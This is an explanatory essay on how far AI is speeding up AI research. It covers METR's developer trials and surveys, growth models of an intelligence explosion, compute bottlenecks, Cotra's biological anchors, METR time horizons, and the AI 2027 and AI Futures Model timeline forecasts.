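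### Why people misjudge their own speedup

In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The team randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and believed afterward that it had saved 20%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract.

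Those tools are now very old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The gap between belief and measurement is more worrying. There is no obvious reason for it to disappear as models improve, since a person who uses AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from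 $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it. A trial of only the nine small tasks would show a 10% saving. With the large task included, total time falls from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. As AI improves, developers will keep more such tasks out of the trial, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

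Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents may again give wishful answers. In early 2026 METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Much of this difference may come from tasks that people wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, AI might let a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the researcher has gained much less than a week of useful work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

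Large self-reported gains also have implications that few people would accept. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and considers a gain that large very unlikely. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A twelvefold gain would be even harder to believe, though the models have improved since the earlier claim.

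OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of ten would rather shrink to six than lose its agents, each remaining person with agents is worth at least 1.7 people without them. The question is still hypothetical, but researchers had to weigh AI against something they value, and their answer is much closer to METR's estimates of value than to the twelvefold claim.

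Counting code doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that if each line were as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagree.

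An eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research output. In a simple economic model, code and other research work are equally important, and output is the square root of their product. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. A stricter model assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, even instant coding would only free enough time to double the number of projects, so useful code could only double. A reader of Kwa's post points out that an eightfold increase in code fits this stricter model only if much of the code is waste.

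Some of the eightfold increase in lines of code may well come from wordier code. If Anthropic's engineers now use twice as many lines as before to do the same job, their output has risen only fourfold, and the gain in the square-root model falls from 2.8 to 2.

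## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

If AI made research 2.8 times as productive and the gain stopped there, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Better AI does more research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on which effect is stronger.

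### The growth model

Most attempts to answer this use a formula based on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of technological progress:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, for example how much useful work a model does per unit of compute. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers speed up progress, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

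When people do the research, R doesn't depend directly on A. With a constant number of researchers, growth slows as A rises, so a steady growth rate requires more and more researchers. If AI running on a fixed stock of chips does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many automated researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

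For example, let β = 1 and suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If λ = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next two doublings take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and the eleventh takes three months. If λ = 0.7, software still keeps improving, but the next two doublings take 14.8 and 18.2 months, and the eleventh takes eight years.

With λ = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months. That can't happen because, as Chan, Winter and colleagues explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Eventually λ/β must fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. The formula could still be accurate for years before that, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until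 they run short of food.

A measure of ability can also become infinite without anything strange happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time is infinite for a 100% reliable system, which need not be infinitely intelligent.

### Published estimates of the ratio

Researchers usually estimate λ/β from the past. If progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Good data on leading AI companies are scarce, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that software research in general may be the most relevant substitute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these estimates:

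| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of λ/β | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes a ratio below 1, and its data are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), the source of that range, uses the number of published papers to measure research effort. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a network component that came to language models from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was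 constant.

Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's staff and compute spending, which imply a ratio just under 1. These figures leave out university research, which OpenAI also draws on. That research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the ratio. However, compute grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues point out that some gains credited to software may have depended on it. If so, the ratio would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

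The research organization Forethought is more confident. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months and concludes that the feedback is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one.

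Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, calculate how fast self-improvement could go. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that the ratio of λ to β stays the same, that neither data nor compute for experiments runs short, and that better software increases the effective number of researchers in proportion.

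A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Most such models cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. Reducing λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio lengthens the 17 months to about 23. That is still extremely fast, so the assumptions about automation and compute matter more than the exact exponents.

### Compute for experiments

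The basic formula leaves out experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. But those AI researchers would also need chips for experiments. How much they could achieve depends on how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

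Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity for a bakery that readily switches between them when prices change. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they get cheaper. If one input is fixed and the other keeps growing, output can keep rising without limit when the elasticity is above 1, but has a ceiling when it is below 1.

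That ceiling may be high enough to allow a large speedup even if a compute bottleneck prevents an explosion. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from wages, compute prices, staff numbers and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two ways of counting compute gave opposite answers:

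| | Total research compute | Number of experiments near the size of the leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Labor and compute are | Strong substitutes | Strong complements, like left and right shoes |
| An explosion requires | λ/β above 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

A negative elasticity is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because calculations became much cheaper, so companies could afford far more compute per researcher, but leading models grew so much that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion implausible in the second case because it would require ideas to get easier to find, and human researchers could then have set one off without AI.

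More efficient software doesn't necessarily remove this bottleneck. It lets researchers do more with each chip, but it improves the leading models equally, so the same chips can still run only the same number of experiments at the leading models' size.

An elasticity of exactly 1 falls between the two results, and labor then counts in proportion to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of that spending goes to compute, leaving about a third for labor. With compute fixed, the effective ratio therefore falls to about a third of its original value, so even their estimate of 1.89 for language models drops to 0.63.

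Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also from September 2026, however, cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would matter little, but if the ratio changed a lot over time, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong.

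A randomized experiment could help decide between the two results. A company would give some teams more researchers, others more compute and others both, then test each team's best methods in a full-size training run. If extra researchers with little compute found methods that also worked at full size, labor could substitute for compute. If those methods worked only in small models, large experiments would be the bottleneck. The full-size runs would be very expensive, which limits who could run the experiment.

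*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI agents as the extra researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* doubts that near-term experiments can settle the larger debate. Today's agents can't complete the whole research process, so they may show diminishing returns that later systems would not. This is a good reason to distrust a trial that uses agents, but it matters less for a trial that uses human researchers.

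### When AI does only part of the research

People still direct most AI research, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models people, AI and compute working together. It multiplies three effects:

1. how much software efficiency improves when research effort increases,
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

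Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if the product of the three effects is above 1. The paper puts the first effect at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model that scores one point higher must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

The paper roughly estimates an average gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. It spreads the fourfold gain from AI that Anthropic staff had reported over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. The fourfold figure is probably too high, in which case the true average is even further below the threshold.

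However, the average could hide a recent rise. Anthropic staff later reported a doubling, to about twelvefold. Taken literally, that would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points above the older one, so the conclusion could change quickly.

The paper's 15% threshold assumes that all research effort can be treated as one quantity, that past returns to research will continue, and that better software helps equally at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest advances help mainly in large training runs, better algorithms would eventually need more chips to be useful.

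Progress could also accelerate only briefly. If a piece of chip code already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also speed up one necessary stage of training but not another, and the slower stage would soon use nearly all the compute. Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to easily checked work such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become superhuman at parts of AI research and still fall short of AGI.

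Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, treats the range of tasks AI can do separately from how efficiently it does them. The basic formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform a star AI researcher, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If AI became more efficient without learning new tasks, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, which would slow progress. If it learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to do more and more work. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

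Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes on new tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In the model, each doubling of this horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio for new tasks is 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. Both did in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model omits shortages of compute for experiments or training, which would make an explosion less likely.

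A shortage of data could be another obstacle. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought expects companies to be able to overcome a shortage by spending money. The researcher Tom Reed replies that AI needs real-world experience to learn research skills, such as designing experiments and coordinating large projects. Reed's objection seems strongest for judging which experiments to run, since it may take months to find out whether a judgment was right.

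### Cotra's arithmetic

METR's assessment suggested that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must have sped up researchers' own work to produce this result:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
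2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, as in the square-root model for code and other research work. With the same compute, labor must therefore speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human staff is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI must add more and more labor to maintain the faster pace. After several months, the required speedup is perhaps tenfold.

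The first step fits the growth rates given earlier. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

Cotra means that everything researchers do would be ten times as fast, which is worth much more than giving each of them nine colleagues.

Cotra notes that tenfold is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported. But responses to OpenAI's headcount question and METR's survey of technical workers suggested gains of only about 1.4 to 2 times. By the same arithmetic, a twofold gain in labor would speed up algorithms by about 40% and overall progress by only about 25%. Either those surveys miss most of the recent gain, or AI labor explains less of the doubling than Cotra assumes.

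Changing the weight on labor doesn't easily close the gap. If labor counted for only a third, as Ho and Whitfill's spending estimate suggests, the required speedup would be two to three cubed, or 8 to 27 times, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The tenfold figure is what a doubling would require under these assumptions, so it isn't separate evidence that the doubling happened.

### Retraining time

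The growth formula treats improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help with research until somebody has trained it. Chan and colleagues note that leading training runs can take three months or more. If every round of self-improvement needed a new three-month run, there could be only four rounds a year.

Ord calls the length of a round of self-improvement the generation time, and shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Halving it each round is quick enough, because infinitely many rounds then fit into two years if the first takes a year. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, and their total time grows without limit. Real rounds surely have some minimum length, so their generation time could not shrink toward zero.

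This makes infinite growth even less plausible, but progress could still accelerate dramatically. Even with rounds of fixed length, it can speed up if each round brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. Ord thinks a likely pattern is that progress accelerates while automation shortens the rounds, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get much shorter, and finally levels off.

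Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model through later training. An agent can test a change to its own harness in seconds, although Ord expects the gains from this to run out soon if the model stays the same. More efficient training also helps. If efficiency doubles, companies can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but they can't get the full benefit of both.

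### Chip design and production

AI can also improve the chips it runs on. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the research that made computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, speed would become infinite after four years.

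Real chip development is much harder to accelerate. Progress has required more and more researchers and money, and factories take years to build no matter how fast their designers think. AI can already help design chips for existing factories, as AlphaEvolve has done, but a company still has to manufacture the chips. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest circuits on today's chips, could take decades to develop. Robots might eventually speed up production, but someone would first have to build the robots.

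Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. This is already happening, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that the larger economic feedback loops will be slower than the software loop. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The hardware loop is probably too slow to start an explosion within months, but it could supply the compute that automated researchers need for their experiments.

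## Forecasts built from computing power and measured trends

The oldest way of predicting when AGI will arrive also starts with chips. Forecasters who use it assume that a machine needs about as much computing power as a human brain to think as well as a person. They estimate that amount, then extend the trend in hardware prices to find when a computer that powerful will become affordable.

### Computers and the brain

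In a 1998 essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which scientists understood better than most brain tissue. He estimated that the retina checks about a million points for edges and movement ten times a second. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, or a billion instructions a second in all. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

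The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that by about 2020, and a machine to pass for human in a typed conversation by 2029. Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, but if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, that difference moves the date by only about 15 years. A 2020 review by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second and judged that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

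Moravec was about right on hardware. In 2022 a gaming graphics card that cost $1,600 could do more than 10^14 low-precision operations a second. These cards did not produce machines that think like people, because that also requires the right software. Today's AI gets its abilities from training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model. At 10^14 operations a second, repeating the training of Grok 4 would take about 160,000 years.

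### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around training in a long draft report in 2020. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method has three steps:

1. Estimate the compute required with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used six biological comparisons, or "anchors". The smallest is a human lifetime of learning: 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) makes 10^24. The largest, about 10^41, is the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Three anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain, and differ in how long it must act before it finds out how well it did (minutes, days or years). Another takes the number of weights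 from the size of the human genome. Cotra gave the three network anchors 65% of the weight and left a 10% chance that none of the six would be enough.
2. Estimate the compute that a developer could afford. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's output. A dollar would buy twice as much compute every two and a half years. Meanwhile, better algorithms would reduce the amount required.
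3. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount, for each anchor, and combine the results by weight.

Suppose the requirement was 10^33 operations in 2020 and algorithms become 30% more efficient each year. By 2025 the requirement has fallen to about 2.7 × 10^32. If a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10^26 in 2025, about 670,000 times too little. Growth in spending and improvements in hardware and algorithms together shrink that gap by a factor of 2.4 each year, so it closes in about 2040. If algorithms had instead become three times as efficient every year since 2020, the gap would close in about 2030.

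Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 in August 2022, mainly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the transformation. Such AI might learn from tasks with quick feedback, which would take less compute. She also allowed for early AI products attracting more investment and speeding up research, and she had seen no sign that scaling was about to fail.

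Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, based mostly on one study of image recognition, while later estimates for language models are about threefold a year. She also left out growth in the length of training runs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that the anchors are uninformative because machines use computation so differently from brains. He is right that we can't tell from a lifetime of brain activity how much training a neural network needs. But the mistake about the rate of algorithmic progress was more damaging. When the gap closes 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by only 2.6 years, or by 1.3 years at the faster rate of the second calculation.

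### METR's time horizon

Cotra had to guess how much compute a given ability would take. METR instead measures the abilities directly, on a scale that works for both weak and strong models. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and METR finds it like this:

1. Researchers collect tasks, mostly in software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original range, from 66 small steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.
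2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. How long the model takes doesn't matter.
3. Each model attempts the same tasks, and a computer scores the results.
4. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length.

One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours, and Naam gives about 4 hours for its horizon at 80% success. Those two points imply that k is 1, so the model would succeed a third of the time on 32-hour tasks. If the curve holds that far, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

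| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The figures up to Opus 4.6 come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for Astra comes from METR's November update, for which Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and now doubles about every 3.6 months according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that pace it would grow from a work week to a work year by about May 2028, or by about the end of 2029 at the older pace.

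The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to only about five weeks of progress at the current pace.

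### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He says METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on contrived tasks. METR itself lists ways its tasks differ from real work, including automatic scoring, no need to cooperate or compete with other agents, and few penalties for mistakes. Such a task would be rewriting a payroll program to pass a set of tests, without having to get three departments to agree on what the program should do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the graph covers only software and that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

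OpenAI's internal data support the complaint about tidiness. In October, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, while the best public models had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Some of that gap comes from how METR times people, since a programmer new to a piece of code may need up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it. At the current pace, a constant tenfold gap would delay real-world results by only about a year, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings.

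Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. A growing gap would be a serious problem for forecasts that extend the trend. But OpenAI's success rates suggest faster growth at lower reliability. In a rough calculation with k equal to 1, the rise between March and October on tasks of two to eight hours corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four to five months. AI may therefore be improving quickly at long tasks but still be slow to become reliable at them.

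Even a perfect measurement of the horizon wouldn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what horizon is long enough. A ten-year software project consists of smaller jobs, so an AI with a horizon of a few months might be able to do all of it. But some decisions may require experience of the whole project. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cut the horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years at 80% success to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). With a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

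### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. The team chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

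The forecasting model behind the story extended METR's time horizon and gave a lot of weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that if the first doubling takes 4 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then no matter how short it was at the start. This is a flaw because the forecast would barely depend on how capable current AI is. Some speeding up is plausible, since going from one-year to two-year projects may take fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, but there was little evidence for the exact figure of 10%.

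titotal also found that a graph the team had published didn't match its model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, acknowledge the error. Measured against the curve on the graph, the time horizon had grown at 66% of the predicted pace, but against a typical run of the actual model it had grown at 104%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that quantitative measures overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. Second Thoughts objects that the overall figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. By the team's own estimate, the speedup of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This was the most important measure because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development.

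### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates research in three stages:

1. Coding. The model estimates how much coding AI can do at each level of effective compute and combines it with human work. Eventually AI can do all of it, and the company has an Automated Coder.
2. Research judgment, which the group calls research taste. This is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Eli Lifland's central estimate is that a top researcher's taste is worth four times a median researcher's. AI's taste improves with effective compute until a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher.
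3. Feedback. Faster coding and better taste improve algorithms. That raises effective compute, which in turn makes AI better at coding and choosing experiments.

The last milestone before superintelligence is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The new model at first pushed back the group's forecasts. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence. The forecasts then moved earlier again.

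| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's | Brendan Halstead's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The ranges around the medians are very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

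### The uplift calculation

The model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up work, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. The group prefers uplift because it is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have.

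A simple version assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until Automated Coder = d × log2((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Here d is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_target is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The uplift's excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

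| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | About May 2030 |

The target of 32 is the full model's median, and changing it affects the forecast much less than changing the doubling time does. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second trial with programmers, as roughly a lower bound on today's uplift.

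The doubling time depends heavily on Anthropic employees' reports of their own uplift. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

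If employees always reported twice the true excess, the exaggeration would cancel out of the estimated doubling time, but not if they became more enthusiastic over the same months. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three and could have been drawn toward dates they already believed, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

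### The November 2026 revision

On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The speedup came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, although research uplift had previously lagged far behind the story's predictions.

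The authors now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. For TED-AI before 2028, their individual probabilities range from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The team used several methods to reach the new forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
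| Extend employees' reports of their own speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software feedback is strong enough for an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

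In the last method, the team runs the model many times with different plausible inputs, discards every run in which AI's effect on progress in November 2026 doesn't match the new estimate, and examines the rest. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September. That seems doubtful, since public models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, though Anthropic's internal models may be better. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

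Very few runs pass the filter, so the February date depends on combinations of inputs that the team considered unlikely in August. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their work might contain mistakes. The simpler methods don't have this problem, but several of them use data from Anthropic, so they aren't six independent confirmations.

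The METR report was the biggest influence on the new forecast, and Anthropic removed most of its strongest evidence before publication. An overall speedup as low as 1.3 would not have surprised METR. If AI caused 80% of that gain, it would account for a speedup of about 1.24. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low end of METR's range would not surprise him.

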